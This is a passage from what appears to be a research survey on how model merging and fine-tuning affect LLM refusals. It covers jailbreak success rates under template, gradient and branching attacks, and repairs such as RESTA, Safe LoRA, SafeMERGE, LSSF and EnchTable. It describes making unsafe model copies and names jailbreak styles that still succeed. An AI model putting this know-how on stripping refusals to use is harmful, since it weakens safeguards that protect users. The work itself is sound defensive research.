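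Shallow refusals help explain why a model can pass a static test and fail under attack, but not why Llama and Phi-4-mini resisted the templates much better than Qwen and Gemma. Ma and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the weights, but their measure of where safety behavior is stored did not separate the two groups.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Gradient search succeeded on 4% of requests against Gemma's mathematics merge, compared with 60% for the templates, but it beat the templates against Phi-4-mini's, 32% to 14%. Kapoor and colleagues tried a branching search, in which an attacking model develops several lines of prompts and keeps the most promising. It succeeded in 57% of runs against unmerged Llama and 33% against unmerged Qwen, the reverse of the order under templates. Qwen was also the attacking model, so its 33% came from attacking itself, which may have affected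 the result. Still, someone who tested a Llama merge only with templates could easily overestimate its safety.

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that merges built from the same pre-trained model share weaknesses, even though they refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. These weaknesses carry over much less to merges built from other pre-trained models.

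### Limits of the comparison

SkillSafe-Bench covers only two donors in its main experiment and no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Its attacks also had limited budgets, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack stopped too early. When Ma and colleagues ran gradient search for five times as many steps, its success rate stayed at 12% on Llama's mathematics merge but rose to 40% on Qwen's.

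They also departed from their advance plan to report a general gap between static and adaptive results as the main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The gap averaged about 20 points for Qwen's safer-looking models, but only 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral. They instead reported that static results don't predict adaptive ones, and disclosed the change. This weaker claim fits the data better, but they chose it after seeing the results. They also made 21 comparisons under gradient search without correcting for the number of tests, so the borderline differences deserve less weight than the large gap between Qwen and Llama under templates.

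Rates from different studies are hard to compare when the judges differ, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates must also estimate comparable quantities. For example, a rate based on one attempt per request differs from one that takes the best of several. Even plain requests can give very different results. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 0% on the 100 requests that Kapoor and colleagues used and 48% on the 400 in SkillSafe-Bench. The two sets of requests came from different collections and had different judges. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with some older scoring methods, changing only the length of the responses could shift the rate by up to 30%.

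Comparing a merged model with its own base, using the same requests, judges and attacks, is more useful. If both fail equally often, as the two versions of Gemma did, changing the merge coefficients is unlikely to help much, and the developer needs a stronger base or more safety training.

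## Restoring safety by merging an aligned model back in

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets, one dataset at a time, and measured each model's average refusal rate across seven collections of harmful requests. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by only 0.3 points but reduced Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%.

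General safety tests can miss a loss of safety in the field a model was fine-tuned for. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial lending prompts, the model cited a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, in 95.8% of its answers, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning.

A developer who finds such a loss of safety usually still has the original aligned model. Merging that model into the fine-tuned one can repair the loss in seconds or minutes, without retraining.

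### Two repairs that act on all the weights

Interpolation moves the fine-tuned model part of the way back toward the aligned model it came from:

θ_repaired = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned

This is the merging formula with the aligned model as the base model and a single task vector scaled by λ. Researchers also interpolate policies trained by reinforcement learning back toward their starting point to limit reward hacking.

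The other repair keeps the fine-tuned weights and adds a safety vector, which is the weights of an aligned model minus those of an unsafe version of it:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

A two-weight example illustrates how the repairs differ. Suppose the first weight controls a skill, the second controls refusals, and the aligned model is (2.0, 3.0). Fine-tuning adds a task part of (1.0, 0) and a harmful part of (0, −0.4), giving (3.0, 2.6). If an unsafe copy of the aligned model has weights (2.0, 2.2), subtracting it from the aligned model gives a safety vector of (0, 0.8), which changes only the weight that controls refusals.

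| Repair | Repaired weights | Task part left | Harmful part left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 2.6) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 2.8) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.25 | (2.25, 2.9) | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Well-aimed safety vector, γ = 0.5 | (3.0, 3.0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Overlapping safety vector, γ = 0.5 | (2.7, 3.0) | 0.7 | 0 |

Interpolation with the aligned model shrinks the harmful change and the task learning by the same proportion, so it can remove all the harm only by removing all the task learning too. A well-aimed safety vector removes the harm without reducing the task skill.

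In the last row, the safety vector overlaps with the task. Making the unsafe copy also changed the first weight, giving (2.6, 2.2), perhaps because both kinds of training taught the model to answer more directly. The safety vector becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and adding half of it removes 30% of the task learning. If the whole fine-tuning change pointed directly opposite to the safety vector, adding the vector would be the same as interpolation.

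The coefficient γ also matters. With γ = 1, the well-aimed vector would raise the second weight to 3.4, above its value in the aligned model, and the repaired model might start refusing harmless requests.

A network's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so interpolation can work better than the example suggests if most of the refusals return before much of the skill is lost.

### RESTA and the safety vector

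Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, a method for repairing fine-tuned models with a safety vector. The obvious way to get this vector, subtracting the pre-alignment model from the aligned one, would also capture changes in helpfulness, because alignment training usually makes a model more helpful as well as safer.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get a vector. Making a safe model unsafe is much easier than making an unsafe model safe, as *LSSF* (2026) also notes. *LSSF* adds only a low-rank part of such a vector.

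They then fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, as well as programming and mathematics. For each dataset they tried full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. They repaired all the models with a coefficient of 0.5 and the same safety vector for each kind of fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the responses to harmful questions.

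Averaged over three benchmarks and the five datasets, the share of harmful responses fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The original model's share was about 1.5%, so the repair fully restored safety on these tests only for the fully fine-tuned models. The 5.1% figure depends on DARE, which Bhardwaj and colleagues used to drop 30% of the fine-tuning changes before adding the safety vector; without DARE, the share was 6.2%.

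The repair was less complete on CatQA, the paper's own benchmark, even though the harmful questions used to build the safety vector came from it. Harmful responses fell from 33.6% to 12.2% with parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 22.2% to 4.3% with full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the original model. The vector was built from English questions and helped less in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, it lowered harmful responses from 55.1% to 37.8% with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, still far above the original model's 15.3%.

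The repair reduced task performance only slightly on average, by 2.4% in relative terms with parameter-efficient fine-tuning and by 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The loss is larger when measured against the gains from fine-tuning. On a programming test, parameter-efficient fine-tuning had raised the score from 11.6% to 15.9%, and the repair lowered it to 14.6%, erasing more than a quarter of the improvement.

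### Later tests of safety vectors

RESTA has done less well on other models. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The attack success rates in the table are averages over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, after RESTA | Math accuracy, fine-tuned | Math accuracy, after RESTA |
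|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 10.6% | 41.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 10.3% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 8.1% | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 6.7% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 1.8% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 4.6% | 69.8% | 57.9% |

RESTA improved safety most on Llama-2-7B, the model Bhardwaj and colleagues had used, but even there accuracy fell by more than four points. On Gemma, safety improved by less than one point and accuracy fell by almost 12. Kim and colleagues ran RESTA as a baseline for a competing method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the response didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, so the attack rates are rough.

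Seth and colleagues instead make their safety vector by giving the original aligned model extra safety training and subtracting the original weights from the new ones. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 0.2 raised the rate to 72.0%, while accuracy on medical questions fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%. Their version of RESTA, with a coefficient of 0.3, raised the refusal rate to just 60.0% and lowered accuracy to 46.5%. It also lowered refusals on a second benchmark from 81.5% to 76.5%. Their version is probably not a fair test of the original RESTA, because their library doesn't appear to use an unsafe copy of the model.

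In a separate run, adding the vector at full strength left the clinical model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and answering 20.7% of medical questions correctly, worse than guessing among four options. A coefficient that is too large can therefore weaken refusals as well as skills.

A moderate coefficient can restore much of a model's refusal rate even after fine-tuning has severely reduced it. For Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on programming data, simple addition raised the average refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%, compared with 78.1% for the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the rate rose from 77.5% to 96.7%, exceeding the original's 80.3%. This higher rate could mean better safety, but the average covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the model also began refusing harmless ones.

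A repair can also restore general refusals without much improving the model's behavior in its own field. In the loan example, a weight repair raised general refusals to 93.5%, slightly above the original model's rate, but the share of lending answers citing a protected attribute fell only from 95.8% to 91.7%. These percentages fit a test of as few as 24 prompts, so the drop may be a single answer.

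### Merging the models from before and after fine-tuning

Interpolation needs no safety vector. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues fine-tuned aligned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on four tasks, using parameter-efficient training, and merged each fine-tuned model with its original. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on held-out data, without considering safety.

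The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success is the share of 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark that the model answered harmfully, according to an automated judge. The original model's rate was 1.2%. The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| Task | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, merged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
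|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.899 | 0.927 |

The merged models were safer and slightly better at their tasks. If interpolation had only shrunk the useful and harmful effects of fine-tuning, task performance should have dropped. Fine-tuning had probably gone too far in some respects, so moving partway back removed some overfitting along with some of the harm. Interpolation also restored much of Llama's general ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened.

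Merging lowered the HEx-PHI attack success rate in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and improved the task score in nine. The gains were smaller for Qwen. When Qwen was fine-tuned on reasoning, merging lowered its attack success rate from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% for the original model. When it was fine-tuned on tool use, merging raised the rate from 8.1% to 9.4%. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting during training, were much less reliable. On the reasoning task, Llama's attack success rate was 36.0% with dropout and 30.7% with weight decay, both worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

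Choosing λ by task score alone worked better for Farn and colleagues than in the merges Hammoud and colleagues studied, where choosing coefficients for accuracy often weakened refusals. One reason is that Farn and colleagues never tried a λ above 0.9, so every merged model moved at least a tenth of the way back toward the aligned one.

But this way of choosing isn't always safe. For Llama's medical task, SLERP and DARE had slightly higher task scores than plain interpolation, but their attack success rates were 24.3% and 23.4%, compared with 4.1% for plain interpolation. Each method had its own λ. With only one task vector, DARE and plain interpolation have the same expected weights at the same λ, so the gap between them probably comes mostly from their different λ values.

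Farn and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether interpolation restores refusals that withstand attacks.

### Combining domain and alignment vectors

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, started from specialist models that had never had safety training. Their experts in medicine and finance came from further training of the pre-trained Llama-3-8B, so the aim was to add refusals rather than restore them. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two vectors to the pre-trained model:

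θ_merged = θ_pre-trained + (θ_expert − θ_pre-trained) + (θ_aligned − θ_pre-trained)

The aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained from the same pre-trained weights. The first and last terms sum to the aligned model, so MergeAlign is the same as adding the expert's task vector to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlike RESTA's safety vector, MergeAlign's alignment vector includes everything the model learned from instruction training, not just refusals.

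The table gives average accuracy on five tests in each field and the percentage of responses judged safe on 659 adversarial prompts.

| Model | Medical accuracy | Safe responses, medical | Finance accuracy | Safe responses, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1% | 98.8% | 70.8% | 98.8% |
| Domain expert | 61.4% | 29.7% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Expert with preference training | 59.8% | 45.8% | 74.1% | 49.6% |
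| SLERP | 62.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 74.1% | 97.9% |

MergeAlign was almost as safe as the aligned model and, on average, almost as accurate as the expert models. In finance, accuracy on some individual tests changed more than the average did. It fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on questions about financial reports and rose from 65.6% to 74.3% on judging the sentiment of financial news.

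The comparison with preference training is less convincing, because Thakkar and colleagues used only 7,000 examples and a parameter-efficient method. Training all the weights raised the medical expert model's share of safe responses on another benchmark from 81.5% to 89.6%, still well below MergeAlign's 99.7%.

The method also worked for a Qwen model specialized in programming, but it made a mathematics specialist both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. The specialist may also have moved too far from the pre-trained model to merge well. Applying DARE first reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

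### What each repair needs and how to choose the coefficient

| Method | Models needed | Safety data needed | Choice of coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Fine-tuned model and its aligned original | None | Best task score on held-out data |
| RESTA | The same two, plus an unsafe copy of the original | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | Fixed at 0.5 |
| MergeAlign | Domain expert, pre-trained model and an aligned model from the same pre-trained weights | None | Fixed at 1 for both vectors |

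Interpolation is the easiest to use, because a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model already has both models. RESTA requires someone to make a harmful model first. Song and Zheng describe this as a practical limit on subtracting any unwanted behavior, since subtraction requires a model that isolates the behavior. Once the safety vector exists, though, a developer can reuse it on other models fine-tuned from the same original.

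None of the three methods used safety measurements to set its coefficient. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried several values on the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions and found that task performance stayed close to its original level up to about γ = 1, while safety approached that of the original Llama. The right value depends on how much safety the model lost in fine-tuning, which varied widely in the SafeTune experiments, so a fixed 0.5 is at best a starting point.

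Another option is to set the coefficient by vector length. *EnchTable* (2025) scales the safety vector to a length comparable to the task vector's, then reduces it further where the two interfere. This keeps a large safety vector from overwhelming the task vector. But the task vector's length doesn't measure how much of the fine-tuning change was harmful.

Another option is to include safety in the score used for tuning, as Hammoud and colleagues did, but the result depends on how much weight safety gets. *SLIM* (2026) merges several specialists, one of them trained for safety, using a score that combines safety with four other abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted best coefficient for the safety specialist was 0.30 when safety counted as much as each of the other abilities, and zero when it counted half as much. For Gemma-2-9B, the same change lowered the coefficient from 0.26 to 0.16.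 These figures are predictions from a fitted model, not results from testing new merges.

Tuning only for refusals has the opposite problem, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. The original tests of RESTA, interpolation and MergeAlign didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and other work suggests this omission matters. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared adding a direction to all of a model's linear layers with a more restricted edit, and adjusted both so that the edited models refused about the same share of harmful requests. The models with the broader edit almost always refused more harmless ones.

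Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired five public models for medicine, law and finance. Merging selected layers with the aligned model raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points, while their own narrower edit raised it by at most 1.3 points. Anyone choosing a merging coefficient therefore needs to test the model on harmless requests, harmful requests and the task itself.

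### Repair after deliberately harmful fine-tuning

The tests of RESTA, interpolation and MergeAlign all used models fine-tuned on harmless data. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired models trained on ordinary instructions, code and mathematics, and used harmful data only to make the safety vector. Farn and colleagues used only harmless datasets and say that repair after harmful fine-tuning remains an open question. Thakkar and colleagues merged experts trained on medical and financial material, and the later tests by Kim and colleagues and by Seth and colleagues also used harmless data.

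RESTA's safety vector is the aligned model's weights minus those of an unsafe copy, so adding the vector to that copy restores the aligned model by definition. This perfect repair isn't evidence that the same vector would repair a model that someone else had trained on different harmful data.

Harmful fine-tuning could be harder to repair because the harmful part of the weight change may be much larger. If the harmful part in the two-weight example were −2.0 instead of −0.4, adding half of the overlapping safety vector would still leave −1.6. Removing all of it would take a coefficient of 2.5, which would also subtract 1.5 from the first weight, more than the task gain of 1.0. Interpolation would need λ = 0.2 to shrink the harmful part to −0.4, and would keep only a fifth of the task gain.

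If the harmful fine-tuning taught nothing useful, the developer could go back to the original aligned model. A repair is more valuable when a useful dataset also contains harmful examples, but these experiments didn't test that case.

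## Repairing only selected layers or directions

Repairs that change every weight can undo much of what a model learned in fine-tuning. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0%. Repairing the model with RESTA then lowered accuracy to 56.3%, erasing more than nine-tenths of the gain.

In the two-weight example, adding half of the overlapping safety vector (−0.6, 0.8) removed 30% of the task learning. Adding half of its second entry alone would have restored refusals without affecting the task. But in a model with billions of weights, nobody knows in advance which changes matter for refusals, so a selective repair needs a way to find them.

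### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind. It repairs models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains an update ΔW that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has about 65,000 trained numbers instead of 17 million.

Safe LoRA compares each layer's update with the change that alignment training made to the same layer:

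V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW

Here ‖V‖ is the length of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by C gives more weight to directions that alignment changed a lot and less to the others. If ρ is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW unchanged.

For example, suppose alignment changed a layer by 0.96 in one direction and 0.28 in another, so that ‖V‖ is 1. C multiplies the first part of an update by 0.92 and the second by 0.08. An update of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.55, 0.06), and its similarity to the original is 0.69. If the threshold were 0.7, Safe LoRA would replace the original update because the similarity is below it.

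By default, the unaligned model is the pre-trained one and the aligned model is its published chat version, so the method needs no data or extra training. V therefore covers more than refusals, as MergeAlign's alignment vector does. Hsu and colleagues also tried a harmfully fine-tuned copy as the unaligned model and got almost the same safety scores.

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on deliberately harmful fine-tuning, which the original tests of RESTA and interpolation didn't cover. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied the repair, GPT-4 gave the model's responses an average harmfulness score of 1.055, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The repaired model also scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. This training set taught no useful skill, so the result doesn't show that the repair can remove harmful behavior without also removing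 task learning. They also trained on a mix of the harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries, and report that the repair reduced the harm while preserving task performance.

The best balance between safety and performance came from replacing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE uses the same test as Safe LoRA but repairs the layers that fail it differently. Instead of projecting the update, it blends the update with one from a safety-trained model:

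ΔW_merged = αΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, if ρ < τ

ΔW_merged = ΔW_fine-tuned, otherwise

To get ΔW_safe, the developer fine-tunes the aligned model on harmful requests paired with safe responses. Djuhera and colleagues tried training sets of 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest model. Like RESTA's safety vector, this model can be reused.

SafeMERGE's best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the safe update usually made up 20% to 30% of the blend. A "layer" here is a single weight matrix with a LoRA update. SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in each Qwen model, or roughly half. Merging as few as eight layers made the models much safer.

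Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and, separately, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives the GSM8K results. "Harmful" is the share of responses to DirectHarm, a collection of harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe. SafeInstruct mixes 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
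|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, accuracy | 22.7% | 27.4% | 26.0% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 11.3% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, accuracy | 58.4% | 70.1% | 72.7% | 60.7% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B, harmful | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
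| Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy | 54.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful | 14.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept almost all of the task accuracy and was the safest repair for three of the four models. The PubMedQA results were similar, except that RESTA made Llama-2 safer than SafeMERGE did (5.8% harmful responses versus 8.1%), but with much lower accuracy (57.1% versus 72.2%). In all twelve further combinations of model and telecommunications dataset, SafeMERGE had the lowest harmful response rate of the repairs, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the fine-tuned model's.

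Three of the repaired models were safer than the originals, largely because of extra safety training. The safety-trained version of Llama-3.1, for instance, gave harmful responses only 6.3% of the time. RESTA and Safe LoRA did not use a safety-trained model, so some of SafeMERGE's advantage over them probably comes from the extra data rather than from choosing layers well. SafeInstruct is a fairer comparison because it used safety examples from the same collection, and SafeMERGE still did better on most tests.

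Whether the similarity score finds unsafe layers is less clear. Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the update is at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it. But reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, so the score stays the same. The score therefore measures whether fine-tuning used the same directions as alignment, but not whether it strengthened or reversed alignment's changes along them. In the example above, an update of (−1, 0) would undo the main change that alignment made, yet it would score a perfect 1 and pass the test.

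The choice of layers mattered in one comparison. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose layers by the distance between the two updates, the Llama-3.1 model's harmful rate was 17.4% and its accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below even the original model's 73.8%. A drop that large may have causes besides poor layer selection. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would test the effect of layer choice more directly.

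Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data and tested only with plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. They also tuned the settings on the benchmarks they report, although a check on one model with separate tuning and test data gave much the same threshold and scores.

### LSSF

LSSF selects directions within each layer rather than whole layers. Its premise is that the useful part of a safety vector has low rank, meaning that it acts along relatively few independent directions. The method has four steps:

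1. Make a safety vector δ as in RESTA, using 500 harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. Run 128 harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model, and find the directions in which each layer's outputs vary most.
3. Keep the r strongest directions and remove the rest of the safety vector.
4. Add what remains to the fine-tuned model.

Leaving out an extra weighting of the strongest directions, the repair is

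θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + αPδ

where P is the matrix that projects onto the chosen directions. The number of directions, r, varies by layer. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the variation in a layer's outputs, it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to an entropy score. LSSF keeps the strongest directions until they account for a set fraction of the total score. With shares of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, for example, the first two directions supply 67% of the entropy and the first three supply 91%. A target of 80% therefore keeps three directions, even though the first two already account for 90% of the variation.

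The experiments in *LSSF* mixed harmful examples into useful datasets. The table shows results for models trained to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. AdvBench, like CatQA, is a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Topic accuracy | AdvBench refused | CatQA refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 63% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RESTA | 25% | 33% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% |
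| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RESTA | 63% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LSSF | 68% | 100% | 99% |

LSSF restored refusals almost completely without lowering accuracy, and increasing the number of harmful examples made little difference. It also worked after full fine-tuning on medical conversations, although a score for similarity to reference answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42 in both models.

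The comparison probably makes RESTA look worse than it is, because it used the whole safety vector, while Bhardwaj and colleagues used half of it. The tests also don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the low-rank part is separable. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, from 68.3% to 20.0% and its instruction-following score from 81.7% to 35.0%. Adding only the low-rank part of that weight change to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate, with scores of 68.5% on BBH and 81.9% on instruction following.

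### EnchTable

EnchTable tries to make a cleaner safety vector before merging it. It starts from a surrogate, an aligned model with the same architecture as the specialist that needs repair. The developer fine-tunes the surrogate on harmful questions and answers, using a linear approximation of the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the surrogate's original weights and ∇f is the gradient of its output with respect to those weights. In this approximation, the effects of two weight changes add up, which should make the resulting safety vector, Δ, less likely to disturb other skills.

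The merge then scales Δ so that its overall length is a fixed fraction of the task vector's, 10% by default. Next, it multiplies each layer of Δ by e^(−s), where s measures how much the main directions of the safety and task vectors overlap in that layer. A layer keeps its full change when s = 0 and 37% of it when s = 1.

*EnchTable* compares several repairs on three public specialist models built on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average unsafe rate on four collections of harmful requests and the average score on each specialist's own tasks. The EnchTable version shown changes only the middle layers' feed-forward parts, which transform each token separately.

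| Method | Code, unsafe | Code, score | Math, unsafe | Math, score | Medical, unsafe | Medical, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.2% | 67.4% | 47.1% | 59.7% | 8.3% | 73.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 56.9% |
| RESTA | 2.0% | 61.6% | 4.2% | 44.3% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
| EnchTable | 1.9% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 59.6% | 0.2% | 73.8% |

For comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 3.0%. EnchTable did less well on a Mistral specialist, lowering its unsafe rate from 64.8% to 15.0%. On a Qwen programming model, EnchTable had about the same unsafe rate as RESTA (5.4% and 5.6%) but scored higher on code.

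Removing either half of the method made it fail. With ordinary harmful fine-tuning instead of the linear version, the code specialist's unsafe rate was 63.7%. Without the two scalings, it was 80.6% and the code score was the same as with no repair. This suggests that the original safety vector was too small to have much effect, so the first scaling probably helped by enlarging it. The fraction also has to be set carefully, because the repaired code model was safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when the fraction was between about 10% and 14%.

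The experiments also covered ten jailbreak methods. Role play, slang and misspellings often succeeded more than 40% of the time against the unrepaired specialists, but less than 10% after the repair. Prompts that misrepresented the purpose of a request still succeeded 25% to 45% of the time against the repaired code and mathematics models.

### Results under one protocol

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a library that compares repairs more evenly by running them on the same fine-tuned models with the same tests.

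Seth and colleagues tuned SafeMERGE, RESTA and simple addition of a safety vector separately on their clinical version of Llama-3.2-3B. SafeMERGE and simple addition both raised the refusal rate on HarmBench to 72.0%. SafeMERGE did better on AdvBench, where its refusal rate was 92.0% compared with 86.5% for simple addition, and on medical questions, with 53.1% accuracy compared with 50.0%. SafeMERGE also outperformed RESTA on all three tests, as Djuhera and colleagues had found.

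In Seth and colleagues' tests, SafeMERGE recovered only about half of the HarmBench refusals that fine-tuning had removed, whereas several of Djuhera and colleagues' repaired models were safer than the originals. One possible reason is that Seth and colleagues trained their safe model on general preferences for helpful and harmless answers, not on safety examples alone. They also used a threshold of 0.95, so the method may have merged most of the layers and been much less selective than intended.

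Safe LoRA's results seem to depend on how the model was fine-tuned. In the SafeTune experiments, which used LoRA, it raised refusals in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on mathematics and improved its GSM8K accuracy by about nine points. In the EnchTable experiments, it cut the unsafe rate of a LoRA-trained code model from 27.3% to 2.7%, below EnchTable's 5.1%. The collapse in the table above occurred in a fully fine-tuned mathematics model, which Safe LoRA was not designed for.

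Across eight model-dataset pairs, the three best weight repairs in SafeTune had refusal rates within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they don't treat such small differences as a ranking. They give no separate scores for LSSF, and EnchTable isn't among the repairs they list. The evidence for those two methods' near-perfect refusal rates therefore comes from their developers' own experiments.

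### The shared assumption

These selective repairs all assume that some identifiable part of the weights controls safety, and that changing it has little effect on anything else. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE look for it in the directions that alignment training changed. LSSF uses the directions most active when the model refuses harmful requests, and EnchTable is designed to isolate the safety part through linear training.

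Seth and colleagues point out that the narrower a repair is, the more it depends on finding the right layers or directions. They also note that researchers dispute whether safety and capability can be separated this way. If the two share directions, even a narrow repair must leave some harmful behavior in place or remove some capability.

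## Whether safety occupies its own subspace of the weights

Selective repairs rely on the idea of a safety subspace, a small set of weight directions proposed as the place where a model stores its safety behavior. The idea combines three claims:

- *Sparsity:* safety depends on a small share of the weights.
- *Low rank:* the weight changes that make a model safer or less safe lie in a few directions, although each direction may involve every weight in a layer.
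- *Separability:* someone can alter those directions without making the model less useful.

Evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for the others. For example, safety would be low-rank but not separable if a model stored its refusals in a few directions that it also used to follow ordinary instructions.

### How to find a subspace and measure overlap

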